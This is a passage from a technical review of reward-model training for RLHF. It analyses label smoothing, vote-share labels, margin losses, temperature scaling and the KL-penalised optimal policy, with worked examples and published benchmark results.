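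Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the learned weights shrinks as the data grow, but they assume the weights and scores are bounded. The theory implies that labels flipped at rate ε require about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as clean ones, or 1.6 times for ε = 0.1 and 25 times for ε = 0.4. In practice the flip rate is unknown. Chowdhury and colleagues recommend choosing it by cross-validation, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests values from 0.05 to 0.2. A single rate is also unrealistic if annotators make more mistakes on close pairs.

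To test the losses, Chowdhury and colleagues had a GPT-2 model write film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the gold reward. They reversed 40% of the labels on 10,000 training pairs, trained reward models for 1,000 steps and optimized policies with PPO. They also trained policies directly with DPO.

| Training | Plain loss, clean labels | Plain loss | Smoothed | Noise-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
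| Reward model, then PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

(The last three columns use noisy labels. The figures are mean gold rewards.)

Smoothing improved the PPO result but harmed the DPO result. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of ranking and scale. The classifier's original labels were consistent, so at this noise level the optimal reward gap is about 0.41 for the plain loss, 0.08 for the smoothed loss and infinite for the corrected loss. If all three PPO runs used the same KL weight, the policies were under very different optimization pressure. Scale can't fully explain the results, because the smoothed model beat the plain one despite its smaller target gaps.

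On a dialogue dataset with no artificial errors, DPO raised a seven-billion-parameter model's win rate by 45.8% over its starting point, compared with 39.2% with smoothing and 51.2% with the correction. The researchers chose a setting of 0.1 because it worked best for the corrected loss and reused it for smoothing, which may have disadvantaged smoothing.

### Labels that follow the model

Iterative Data Smoothing, the remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose for infinite gaps, gives each pair its own changing label. Each round has two steps:

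1. Update the reward model by gradient descent on the current labels.
2. Replace each label y with (1 − b) · y + b · σ(Δ), where σ(Δ) is the updated model's prediction and b is the label step.

The recorded winner's label starts at 100%. In the neural experiments b, the weight on the model's prediction, was 0.7. If the model gives the recorded winner a 95% chance after the first round, the new label is 96.5%. If it gives a 50% chance, the new label is 65%. At 27%, the label falls to 49%, which slightly favors the response the annotator rejected. After three rounds, the original label has a weight of 0.3³, or 2.7%.

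Rarely compared items keep small score gaps because their labels soften before their scores can move far. Each comparison moves the scores a little, so the scores of a frequently compared pair move quickly. If b is small enough, that pair's gap reaches the log odds while its labels are still close to their original values. The scores of a rarely compared pair hardly move, so the model keeps predicting about 50%, the label drifts towards 50%, and the updates to the scores shrink.

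For a single undisputed pair, the final gap has a simple formula. Suppose each round adds h · (y − σ(Δ)) to the gap, where h is larger for pairs that appear more often. If we treat the rounds as continuous time, the quantity Δ/h + y/b stays constant, and a pair that starts with a gap of zero and a label of 1 settles where

σ(−Δ) = (b/h) · Δ

This is the same condition as for a squared penalty on the gap with strength λ = b/h.

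| h/b | Final gap |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 |

In the earlier three-armed example, suitable step sizes give a gap of 0.95 between arms 1 and 2, close to the true value. If arm 3 wins its only comparison, its score rises by 0.03, so arm 1 still has the highest score.

Once every label equals the model's prediction, the gradient is zero, whatever the gaps are. Zhu and colleagues instead conclude in their Theorem 3.3 that training can come to rest only at a gap of zero with a label of 50%, so even well-measured gaps would eventually vanish. The results differ because their equations use one shared label for the comparisons an arm won and those it lost, while the algorithm updates each comparison separately.

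The theorem also bounds the error for frequently compared pairs if training stops before the labels have moved much. For unanimous pairs, the bound on the error in probability is 1, which is uninformative because the error can never exceed 1. The bound also does not apply to the neural experiments, in which a label moves 70% of the way to the model's prediction in each epoch.

Zhu and colleagues ran their bandit experiments with the lopsided pattern of comparisons from their theory. They used 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 arms, a learning rate of 0.01 and a label step of 0.001. Maximum likelihood overfitted, and so did a pessimistic version that subtracts more from the scores of rarely compared arms. With Iterative Data Smoothing, the test loss kept falling until it converged, and the policy reached the best reward under a loose KL constraint. The results come from one random seed on a problem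 designed to make maximum likelihood fail.

In the neural experiments, held-out loss kept falling with Iterative Data Smoothing, without the rise described earlier. Zhu and colleagues then trained a 125-million-parameter policy against the best checkpoint from each method, with a KL weight of 0.001. Within a few thousand steps, the gold reward fell with the ordinary reward model but continued to rise with the smoothed one.

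On the summarization dataset, the reward models differed little in loss and accuracy, but the policies differed substantially. The size of the scores could explain this, since the same KL weight restricts the policy more when the gaps between scores are smaller, but the experiments didn't isolate that effect. Zhu and colleagues also found it helpful to return to the best checkpoint after each epoch, because bad labels from one epoch could damage the model in the next.

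### Labels from votes and grades

If several annotators judge each pair, the share of votes can serve as the label. A pair that splits annotators then gets a smaller target gap than one on which they agree. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that minimizing the logistic loss with these labels amounts to minimizing the KL divergence between the observed votes and the predicted probabilities.

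Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use vote shares from four datasets:

| Dataset | Raters per pair | Average majority share | Log odds of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4.0 | 63% | 0.53 |
| HelpSteer2 | 3.5 | 74% | 1.05 |
| PersonalLLM | 10 (scores from models) | 76% | 1.15 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 7.56 | 84% | 1.66 |

All four values in the last column are below 2.20, so uniform smoothing with α = 0.1 would leave the target for a typical pair too high. Small numbers of votes also exaggerate agreement. For example, four people tossing coins would produce an average majority share of 69%. MultiPref's figure is even lower, so ties or the selection of pairs probably affected it.

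Vote shares don't bound the gap when the votes are unanimous, which happens often with three or four raters. Adding one imaginary vote for each response keeps the target gap finite. The target is then 0.69 for one vote out of one, 1.61 for four out of four and 2.40 for ten out of ten, so the smoothing weakens as the number of votes grows.

Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of up to eight reward models, in which each model votes for the response it scores higher. On held-out prompts, two to four models matched the annotators' vote shares better than any single model casting all-or-nothing votes could. This doesn't show that a single Bradley-Terry model, which predicts probabilities, would do worse. If annotators split 75% to 25% on a pair, an all-or-nothing vote has a squared error of at least 0.0625, whereas a Bradley-Terry score gap of 1.10 predicts about 75% and has almost no error.

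Evidence from other classification tasks suggests that training on vote shares helps, partly by reducing overconfidence. In *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), soft labels gave a KL divergence from the annotators' distribution of 0.356, compared with 0.575 for majority labels. But *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) finds that, when judging the severity of cyberbullying, adjusting the confidence of a model trained on majority labels recovers much of the benefit. Its Brier score, a squared error for probabilities, fell from 0.294 to 0.182, about half the distance to the best possible score. Researchers would need to compare vote shares with uniform smoothing to find out what the votes themselves contribute, and *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) finds that earlier work lacks this control.

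Grades add information about the quality of each response rather than the share of people who prefer it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* labels responses as good, normal or bad, and trains the model to put most of its probability in the matching part of a bounded rating scale. This keeps two good responses from ending up at opposite ends of the scale, even though one was preferred to the other. Adding grades raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points across four model sizes, but lowered RewardBench accuracy by 0.2 to 2.4 points.

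### Accuracy as a test of smoothing

The clearest evidence against uniform smoothing comes from *When Distance Distracts*, which compares several losses with NormBT, its method of reweighting pairs by representation distance. With α = 0.1 and one epoch of training, smoothing lowered accuracy on RewardBench for both base models:

| Base model | Loss | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
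|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it | Plain | 95.25 | 40.35 | 77.97 | 75.41 | 72.25 |
| gemma-2b-it | Smoothed | 93.85 | 37.72 | 75.95 | 72.28 | 69.95 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Plain | 95.53 | 49.89 | 81.69 | 71.70 | 75.24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Smoothed | 95.53 | 49.78 | 79.73 | 72.52 | 74.39 |

The paper's explanation is that smoothing weakens every update and so does the most harm where updates are already small, as in reasoning pairs with similar representations. The results for gemma fit this explanation, but reasoning accuracy rose slightly for Llama. Combining smoothing with NormBT raised gemma's average to 73.46, almost the same as the 73.57 from NormBT alone, so the damage isn't inevitable. These comparisons appear to use one run per setting, so the smaller drop of 0.85 points could be chance.

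Smoothing had the opposite effect in *GRAM* (2025), which trains a generative reward model. This type of model uses a language model's output to judge responses. Ordinary smoothing raised accuracy from 68.4% to 69.1% on one test and from 82.1% to 82.5% on another. A variant designed for the model reached 70.6% and 83.6%.

Accuracy and the best-of-n tests in *When Distance Distracts* cannot measure the main benefit expected of smoothing, because dividing every score by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. A fairer test would measure held-out loss, the stability of the reward scale between training runs, and the gold reward of policies trained at several values of β. Calibration tests should use vote shares where possible. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* points out that the standard calibration error treats a model as underconfident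 if it predicts 62% when 62% of people chose that answer.

The loss of accuracy still matters. Developers can correct a uniformly inflated scale after training by dividing the scores by a constant, but this leaves the ranking unchanged and so cannot recover lost accuracy. Smoothing would justify a two-point drop only if it fixed something that division cannot, such as gaps that have grown unevenly.

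## Margin terms

Annotators can often tell how much better one response is, but the plain Bradley-Terry loss uses only which response they preferred. A margin term m makes the loss also depend on the strength of the preference. Most margin terms widen score gaps, unlike the penalties and soft labels described above, which limit them.

### Inside or outside the logarithm

Researchers use the word "margin" for two different losses:

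inner margin: −log σ(Δ − m)

outer margin: −m · log σ(Δ)

With an inner margin of m, a pair's reward gap must be wider by m to give the same loss as it would without the margin. An outer margin multiplies the pair's loss by m, as if the pair appeared m times in the data. When m is zero, the inner version is the same as the plain loss, but in the outer version the pair adds nothing to the loss.

Neither loss has a finite optimum on separable data. The push on the gap is σ(m − Δ) with an inner margin and m · σ(−Δ) with an outer one, and both are positive at every gap. In the earlier single-pair example, the gap follows Δ + e^(Δ−m) = t + e^(−m) with an inner margin and Δ + e^Δ = mt + 1 with an outer one:

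| Steps t | Plain loss (or outer, m = 1) | Outer, m = 3 | Inner, m = 1 | Inner, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 1.07 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 10.3 | 10.2 | 12.2 |

In a long training run, an outer margin acts like a small inner one. When the gap Δ is wide, the plain loss is close to e^(−Δ). Multiplying it by m gives m · e^(−Δ) = e^(−(Δ − ln m)), so a weight of 3 widens the gap by only ln 3, or about 1.1. In a short run, the outer margin separates strong preferences from slight ones more sharply than the inner margin does. At a gap of zero, the outer margin's gradient is three times as large for m = 3 as for m = 1, while the inner margin's is only 1.3 times as large (0.95 compared with 0.73).

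The two losses also differ when annotators disagree. Suppose 90% prefer response A and every label has m = 3. With an outer margin, the weights cancel and the best reward gap is 2.2, which corresponds to 90% agreement. With an inner margin, the best gap is 5.1, which would wrongly imply 99.4% agreement.

The weights don't cancel if one side's preference is stronger than the other's. If six annotators say A is much better (m = 3) and four say B is slightly better (m = 1), the outer margin gives a reward gap of ln(18/4) ≈ 1.5, while an unweighted vote count gives ln(6/4) ≈ 0.4. The gap then reflects how strongly people feel as well as how many agree. This partly addresses Whitfill and Slocum's complaint that agreement is a poor guide to importance, but the gap no longer predicts how often people will choose A.

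### The Llama 2 experiments

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, used an inner margin based on four grades of preference. Meta tested two sets of margins on its helpfulness reward model:

| Annotator's rating | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small | Accuracy, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
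| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
| All pairs | | | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |

The overall gain is about half a point. Tripling the margins raised accuracy by 0.3 points on the strongest preferences and lowered it by 0.7 on the closest ones. Meta considered accuracy on clearly different responses the most important for improving its chat model, which is a reason to use a margin.

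The report's appendix also plots the scores on the test set. Margins pushed them towards two extremes, a "binary split pattern" that grew stronger with larger margins. Wider gaps between scores might be enough to produce this pattern. Elsewhere the report gives scores after a sigmoid, which squeezes them between 0 and 1. If the plot does the same, scores that grow in magnitude would pile up at both ends. According to the appendix, reinforcement-learning algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to changes in the reward distribution, and calibration needs more work. The experiment covered only reward models, so it didn't measure the effect on a policy.

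Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the improvements diminished as the data grew. Annotators had also given more pairs the lowest grade, for which the margin is zero, as Llama 2's chat model improved, and this may have contributed. Lambert notes that using preference strength has not become standard practice.

### A matched comparison

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) compared the plain loss and both kinds of margin on the same data. They asked three to five annotators per pair whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other, which gave margins of 1, 2 and 3. They then averaged the three most similar ratings to get one label per pair. They discarded the 10% of tasks with widely spread ratings and the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero. This filtering makes the labels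 more reliable but removes much of the disagreement that would limit the reward gaps.

The remaining 6,766 training pairs provided one epoch of about 53 updates for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. More than one epoch raised the validation loss drastically and lowered accuracy on RewardBench. Some runs started from a model that the team had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings:

| Starting point | Loss | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
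|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | Plain | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 |
| Instruct model | Inner margin | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.5 |
| Instruct model | Outer margin | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness model | Plain | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness model | Inner margin | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness model | Outer margin | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 | 93.7 |

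The outer margin scored highest from both starting points, and it was the only loss that improved on the helpfulness model's own score of 93.0. Wang and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each loss, but they used RewardBench to choose between checkpoints, so the scores for all three losses are probably somewhat too high.

They argue that the inner margin penalizes predictions that are already right. Suppose annotators rated a response much better (m = 3) and the model ranks it correctly with a gap of 1. The inner-margin loss is 2.13, as high as when the model gets a slight preference wrong by 1. Their eight worked cases appear below, with the push on each gap added:

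| Gap Δ | Margin m | Plain loss | Inner loss | Outer loss | Inner push | Outer push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
| −3 | 1 | 3.05 | 4.02 | 3.05 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
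| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

The argument needs adjusting because training depends on the slope of the loss, not its height. In the example, the outer margin pushes almost as hard as the inner one (0.81 versus 0.88). Neither push can directly undo the correct ranking, since both widen the gap. The losses differ mainly when the model ranks a pair wrongly. If it gets the same strong preference wrong by 3, the inner push rises only to 1.00, but the outer push rises to 2.86. With an inner margin, correctly ranked strong preferences therefore take up nearly as much of each update as badly misranked ones. Since all pairs share a network, this can crowd out more important corrections.

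Wang and colleagues also expect the outer margin to be more robust to labelling errors, because annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences, which it weights less. The source of the strength labels seems to matter. When they replaced the direct comparisons with differences between separately collected helpfulness ratings, the best recipe's score fell from 93.7 to 92.9.

The choice of loss made little difference in DPO. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 40.4% for the plain loss, 41.1% for the inner margin and 41.0% for the outer margin, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. The inner margin may have had little effect as a margin in this test. In DPO, the score gap is β times a difference in log probability ratios, and the best inner-margin run used β = 0.001. A gap of 3 would therefore require a difference of 3,000, far more than ordinary training is likely to produce. The push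 stays near σ(m), which is 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 for the three grades, so the margin just gives pairs with larger margins slightly more weight.

The outer margin did not keep the scores in a narrow range. On RewardBench responses, the team's best reward model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response scoring −15 was as likely to be the preferred one as the rejected one. Some of this range may come from a final step that moved the model's weights 52% further in the direction they had changed during training.

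### Margins computed by a model

Collecting grades costs money, and annotators use rating scales differently. Several teams have therefore obtained the margins from a language model or computed them from the model being trained.

Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, had GPT-4 grade preferences in a public dialogue dataset. Inner margins based on these grades raised accuracy from 64.3% to 65.6% on the graded pairs and from 60.8% to 61.7% on the dataset's ordinary test set. They then proposed a margin that needs no grades. If a pair's gap Δ is below its batch's average gap μ, its loss becomes −log σ(Δ − μ). Other pairs keep the plain loss.

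Under the plain loss, the gaps grow only logarithmically, but this design removes that slowdown. If training treats μ as a constant, a pair with a below-average gap receives a push of more than 0.5, however wide the gap is. Two pairs with slightly different gaps would alternately fall below average, and their mean gap would rise by about a quarter of a unit per step, in the units of the single-pair example. Qin and colleagues want a larger average gap because they take it as a sign that a model distinguishes responses well, but doubling every score would double the average gap without changing the ranking.

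Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, ask annotators to compare two preferences and choose the stronger. The gap of the weaker preference, Δ_w, then becomes an inner margin for the stronger one, Δ_s:

loss = −log σ(Δ_s − Δ_w)

The gradient computation treats Δ_w as a constant, because otherwise the model could also lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

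The margins grow with the scores. If ten preferences are ordered from weakest to strongest and each reward gap is 2 units larger than the one before, the largest gap exceeds the smallest by 18 units. In the DPO version that Chittepu and colleagues tested, unbounded margins made the loss fluctuate rapidly and could make it explode. They therefore limited the margin to a fixed range and computed it from a slowly updated copy of the policy. The reward gap itself remains unlimited, so the loss still has no finite optimum on separable data.

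The main test used UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by language models, and relied on those scores to decide which of two preferences was stronger. In one version of the training set, every preference appeared equally often as the stronger one. The model trained on this version ranked about 8 percentage points more test pairs correctly than the nearest baseline, and it also beat a model trained with an inner margin equal to the true score difference. More accurate information about strength therefore can't explain the gain. One possible reason is that margins taken from the model's own reward gaps match its current scale, whereas UltraFeedback's scores use a different one.

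The improvement came from weak preferences, while accuracy on strong ones fell. A second version paired preferences at random, so strong preferences were more often the stronger of the two, which had much the same effect as giving them an outer margin. This version was less accurate on the test pairs, but its reward gaps correlated better with the true score differences, and it beat every baseline on RewardBench overall. Chittepu and colleagues recommend it when the quality of the generated text matters most.

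Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, designed a margin for judging role-play, where the reward model keeps its ability to generate text. The margin is

M = log P(preferred response) − log P(rejected response)

where P is the probability that the reward model itself would write the response. If the model finds the preferred response less likely than the rejected one, the margin is negative and the push on the gap is weaker. Fang and colleagues interpret M as the model's confidence in the label.

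If r is the score of a response, then Δ − M is the difference in r − log P between the two responses, so the method fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to r − log P. If that model predicts preferences correctly, the final reward r is its score plus log P, which favours text that the language model would be likely to write. This may help in role-play if likely text is also in character. But the published formula for M sums log probabilities over tokens, so r would also favour shorter responses.

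The model could also lower the loss by making rejected responses more likely, which reduces M. A second term that trains the model to predict text counteracts this. Removing that term lowered agreement with annotators by 3.6 points for consistency with a character's background and 4.9 points for the character's attractiveness.

With this term and the adaptive margin, agreement rose from 56.5% to 68.6% for consistency and from 55.1% to 66.4% for attractiveness. The plain models were barely better than guessing, so these gains may not hold for stronger baselines. On general preference data, the method raised RewardBench accuracy from 87.4% to 90.5%, with most of the gain in reasoning. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, it raised accuracy from 66.8% to 68.1%, though accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 10.7 points. The text-prediction term may also account for part of these gains.

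### Comparisons with the plain loss

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with eight losses that they describe as increasing the score gap. None of these losses used graded preferences, so any margin was the same for every pair. Some nevertheless limit the gap, so the results help to test whether a limit improves accuracy:

| Loss | Best gap for an undisputed pair | RewardBench average |
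|---|---|---|
| Plain | infinite | 93.8 |
| Plain with temperature | infinite | 93.7 |
| Focal, which gives easy pairs less weight | infinite | 93.6 |
| Focal with a penalty on near-ties | infinite | 93.4 |
| Hinge, max(0, m − Δ) | any gap of at least m | 93.3 |
| Tempered logarithm | infinite | 92.9 |
| Squared error, (Δ − m)² | exactly m | 92.3 |
| Separate classification of each response | infinite | 87.6 |

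The squared error is the only loss here that shrinks wide gaps. It did slightly better than the plain loss on safety and reasoning but scored 5.6 points lower on chat. It requires the same gap for slight and overwhelming preferences, which is probably a drawback. The hinge loss stops widening the gap at m. It scored half a point lower than the plain loss here, and its deficit in the experiments by Hong and colleagues was similarly small. Separate classification was the least accurate. It consists of the two terms that margin-boosting adds to the plain loss, and it probably does badly for the same reason as margin-boosting.

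Most of the other differences are too small to rank the losses reliably. Removing training prompts that overlapped with RewardBench changed the plain model's score by 0.5 points, as much as switching to the hinge loss did. Neither this comparison nor the accuracy tests of smoothing can show whether a limited scale helps in policy training.

Experiments with graded margins give mixed results. All the figures below are percentages of pairs ranked correctly, and the inner margin on Meta's data is the small one:

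| Training data and test | Plain | Inner margin | Outer margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's helpfulness data | 62.5 | 63.0 | |
| Public dialogue data, GPT-4 grades | 60.8 | 61.7 | |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, from the instruct model | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, from the helpfulness model | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |
| Skywork data, GPT-4o margins, RewardBench | 87.4 | 88.2 | |
| Skywork data, GPT-4o margins, JudgeBench | 66.8 | 66.2 | |
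| Unified-Feedback, gemma-2b-it | 72.25 | 71.23 | 72.53 |
| Unified-Feedback, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 75.24 | 74.15 | 74.84 |

The outer margin beats the inner one in all four direct comparisons, but it beats the plain loss in only three. The last two rows come from *When Distance Distracts*, which tested both margins as baselines for NormBT and suggests that the models may have overfitted to noisy margin labels. Unified-Feedback combines several datasets, so a difference of 2 may also mean different things across them. An inner margin is particularly sensitive to this, because it treats the difference as an amount of reward.

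The inner margin also lowered accuracy on Chat-Hard, which pairs good answers with better ones, by 2.9 points for gemma and 2.3 for Llama. The instruct model had earlier shown a similar loss of 1.8 points, and Meta's large margins slightly hurt accuracy on near-ties. Inner margins may therefore improve the ranking of obvious pairs but worsen the ranking of subtle ones.

Later work still uses the outer form. *AdaJudge* (2026) weights each pair by the square root of the preference magnitude, so a threefold difference in magnitude becomes a 1.7-fold difference in weight. It combines this with the focal loss, which multiplies the plain loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the predicted chance of the observed choice. When the gap Δ is wide, the gradient shrinks like e^(−(1+γ)Δ). Ten times as many steps of gradient descent therefore add about 2.3/(1 + γ) to the gap instead of 2.3, so the gap keeps growing,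 but more slowly.

### Preference strength and the reward scale

A margin is useful for making some reward gaps wider than others, but it can't fix the overall scale. On separable data, its relative effect also shrinks as training continues. With an inner margin, the gap for a strong preference stays about m larger than the gap for a near-tie, but both gaps keep growing, so their ratio approaches 1. The same margin may also be hard to meet for a model whose gaps are around 1 and almost irrelevant for one whose gaps are around 30.

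Changing the margins can change the reward scale without improving the ranking. Meta's small and large margins gave almost the same accuracy, but the large ones made the scores more extreme.

Combining a margin with a penalty on the gap would avoid the dilution. With an inner margin and the earlier penalty (λ/2)Δ², the gap settles where σ(m − Δ) = λΔ:

| Margin m | Gap after 100 steps, no penalty | Gap after 10,000 steps, no penalty | Final gap with λ = 0.01 |
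|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 10.2 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 11.2 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 12.2 | 5.8 |

Without the penalty, the ratio of the widest gap to the narrowest falls from 1.6 after 100 steps to 1.3 after 10,000. With the penalty, it settles at 1.7.

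## Temperature, normalization and the strength of the KL penalty

Penalties, soft labels and margin terms change a reward model's scores during its training. Developers can also rescale the scores once the reward model is trained, either before or during policy training. The effect of any rescaling follows from the formula for the policy that maximizes the KL-penalised objective.

### The best policy for a given reward

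For a single prompt, the objective is the average, over the responses y that the policy writes, of

r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give a short proof of which policy maximizes it. Dividing by β and collecting everything into one logarithm gives the average of

−log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)) )

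The values π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) add up to some number Z over all responses. Dividing them by Z makes them a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective divided by β then equals log Z − KL(π ‖ π*). Z doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* maximizes the objective.

For two responses A and B with a score gap Δ, Z cancels. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses the formula in this form:

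log odds of A over B under π* = log odds under π_ref + Δ/β

The best policy depends on the reward r and β only through the ratio r/β, so multiplying every reward by c gives the same best policy as dividing β by c.

Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and β = 1. The policy gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 88% if the reward gap is 2, and 99.995% if it is 10. If the scores are calibrated, so that gaps equal the log odds of preference, the policy produces that response as often as annotators prefer it. Inflated scores make the policy produce it more often than annotators prefer it.

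Inflation matters more for responses that the reference policy would almost never write. Suppose a response has a reference probability of one in a million and scores 3 points above all the others, which are tied. With β = 1, the best policy writes it about 20 times in a million. If every score gap grows fivefold, the best policy writes it 77% of the time. The KL penalty is the main protection when the reward model has overrated such a response, and uniform growth in the scores removes that protection without changing any rankings.

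The formula describes the end point of policy training, which real runs seldom reach. At β = 0.05, the value Hong and colleagues used in their controlled experiment, a reward gap of 2.2 would multiply the odds by e^44. In a run that stops earlier, the reward scale also affects how fast the policy changes, because larger rewards produce larger gradients unless the optimizer or a normalization step cancels the increase.

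The best policy depends on the reference policy as well as on β. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how spread out the policy's responses are. The best policy is then proportional to e^(r/α), where α is the weight of the bonus. This is the same formula with a reference policy that gives all texts equal probability. In summarization experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, every run with this objective overoptimized and none beat the starting model, even at learning rates of 0.0000001 and below. Training with a KL penalty stayed stable at a learning rate ten times higher. The experiments used single runs and divided the bonus by response length, so they don't test the formula exactly, but they suggest that a temperature on the rewards is a poor substitute for a reference policy.

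### When only one prompt is inflated

If all gaps have grown by the same factor, multiplying β by that factor restores the intended policy. Uneven growth has no such remedy. Take two prompts, each with two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy. The gap should be 2 on both, but the reward model has inflated the second to 10:

| β | Better response, prompt 1 (gap 2) | Better response, prompt 2 (gap 10) |
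|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 99.995% |
| 2 | 73% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 60% | 88% |

With β = 1, only the first prompt gets the intended 88%, and with β = 5, only the second does. No single β works for both, because the log odds on the second prompt are always five times those on the first.

*InfAlign* (2024) provides some evidence that the spread of scores differs between prompts. The researchers trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness data, scored 100 responses from the reference policy to each of ten prompts, and plotted each score against its rank among the responses to the same prompt. The plots departed from a straight diagonal on most prompts, by amounts that varied between prompts. The researchers call this miscalibration, but they define a calibrated score as one that equals the response's rank, so the result doesn't show that predicted preferences are wrong. Some prompts also deserve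 wider score gaps than others, and only comparison with human agreement can distinguish them from prompts whose gaps are inflated.

### Temperature during reward-model training

Training with a temperature T replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with −log σ(Δ/T), where Δ is the reward gap between the two responses. If a share p of annotators prefer one response, the gap that minimizes the loss is T times the log odds of p. A temperature of 2 therefore doubles every score without changing any predicted probability. On separable data, this gap is still infinite.

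Temperature also changes the step size. In the earlier single-pair example, let u = Δ/T be the gap after division, which determines the prediction. The gradient contains a factor of 1/T, and converting the gap into u contributes another, so u grows as if the learning rate were 1/T² times as large:

| T | Gap Δ after 100 steps | Predicted preference | Gap Δ with the learning rate multiplied by T² |
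|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 99.7% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 99.0% | 4.6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 95.8% | 9.1 |

The predicted preference in the last column is 99.0% in every row, so the rows differ only in their units. Adam cancels constant factors in the gradient, so with Adam the correction is T instead of T². This fits the Skywork comparison by Liu and colleagues, in which adding a temperature hardly changed accuracy.

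The equivalence fails if the loss also contains a penalty on the scores or an inner margin. A squared penalty on Δ is T² times as strong in terms of u = Δ/T, and an inner margin subtracted before the division is also divided by T. Changing the temperature therefore changes the effective penalty and margin unless developers rescale them.

### Temperature fitted after training

Temperature is more useful once the reward model has finished training. Developers freeze the model and choose the single value of T that minimizes the average of log(1 + e^(−Δ/T)) over held-out comparisons. Guo and colleagues popularized this method for neural-network classifiers in 2017 under the name temperature scaling.

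Unlike the training loss on separable data, this fit usually has a finite answer, because held-out errors penalize excessive confidence. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the conditions for classifiers in general. The loss is strictly convex in 1/T, so it has at most one minimum. A minimum exists if the model gets at least one held-out item wrong and the loss initially falls as 1/T rises from zero. For preference pairs, the initial slope is minus half the average gap, so the fit is finite if the model misranks at least one held-out pair and the average gap still favours the preferred responses.

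The earlier model has gaps of 4.95 but ranks 75% of new pairs correctly, so its gaps should be 1.10, the log odds of 75%. This gives T = 4.95/1.10 = 4.5. Fitting T takes little data because it is the only parameter. With 1,000 held-out pairs, the standard error of the log odds is about 0.07, which determines T to within about 7%.

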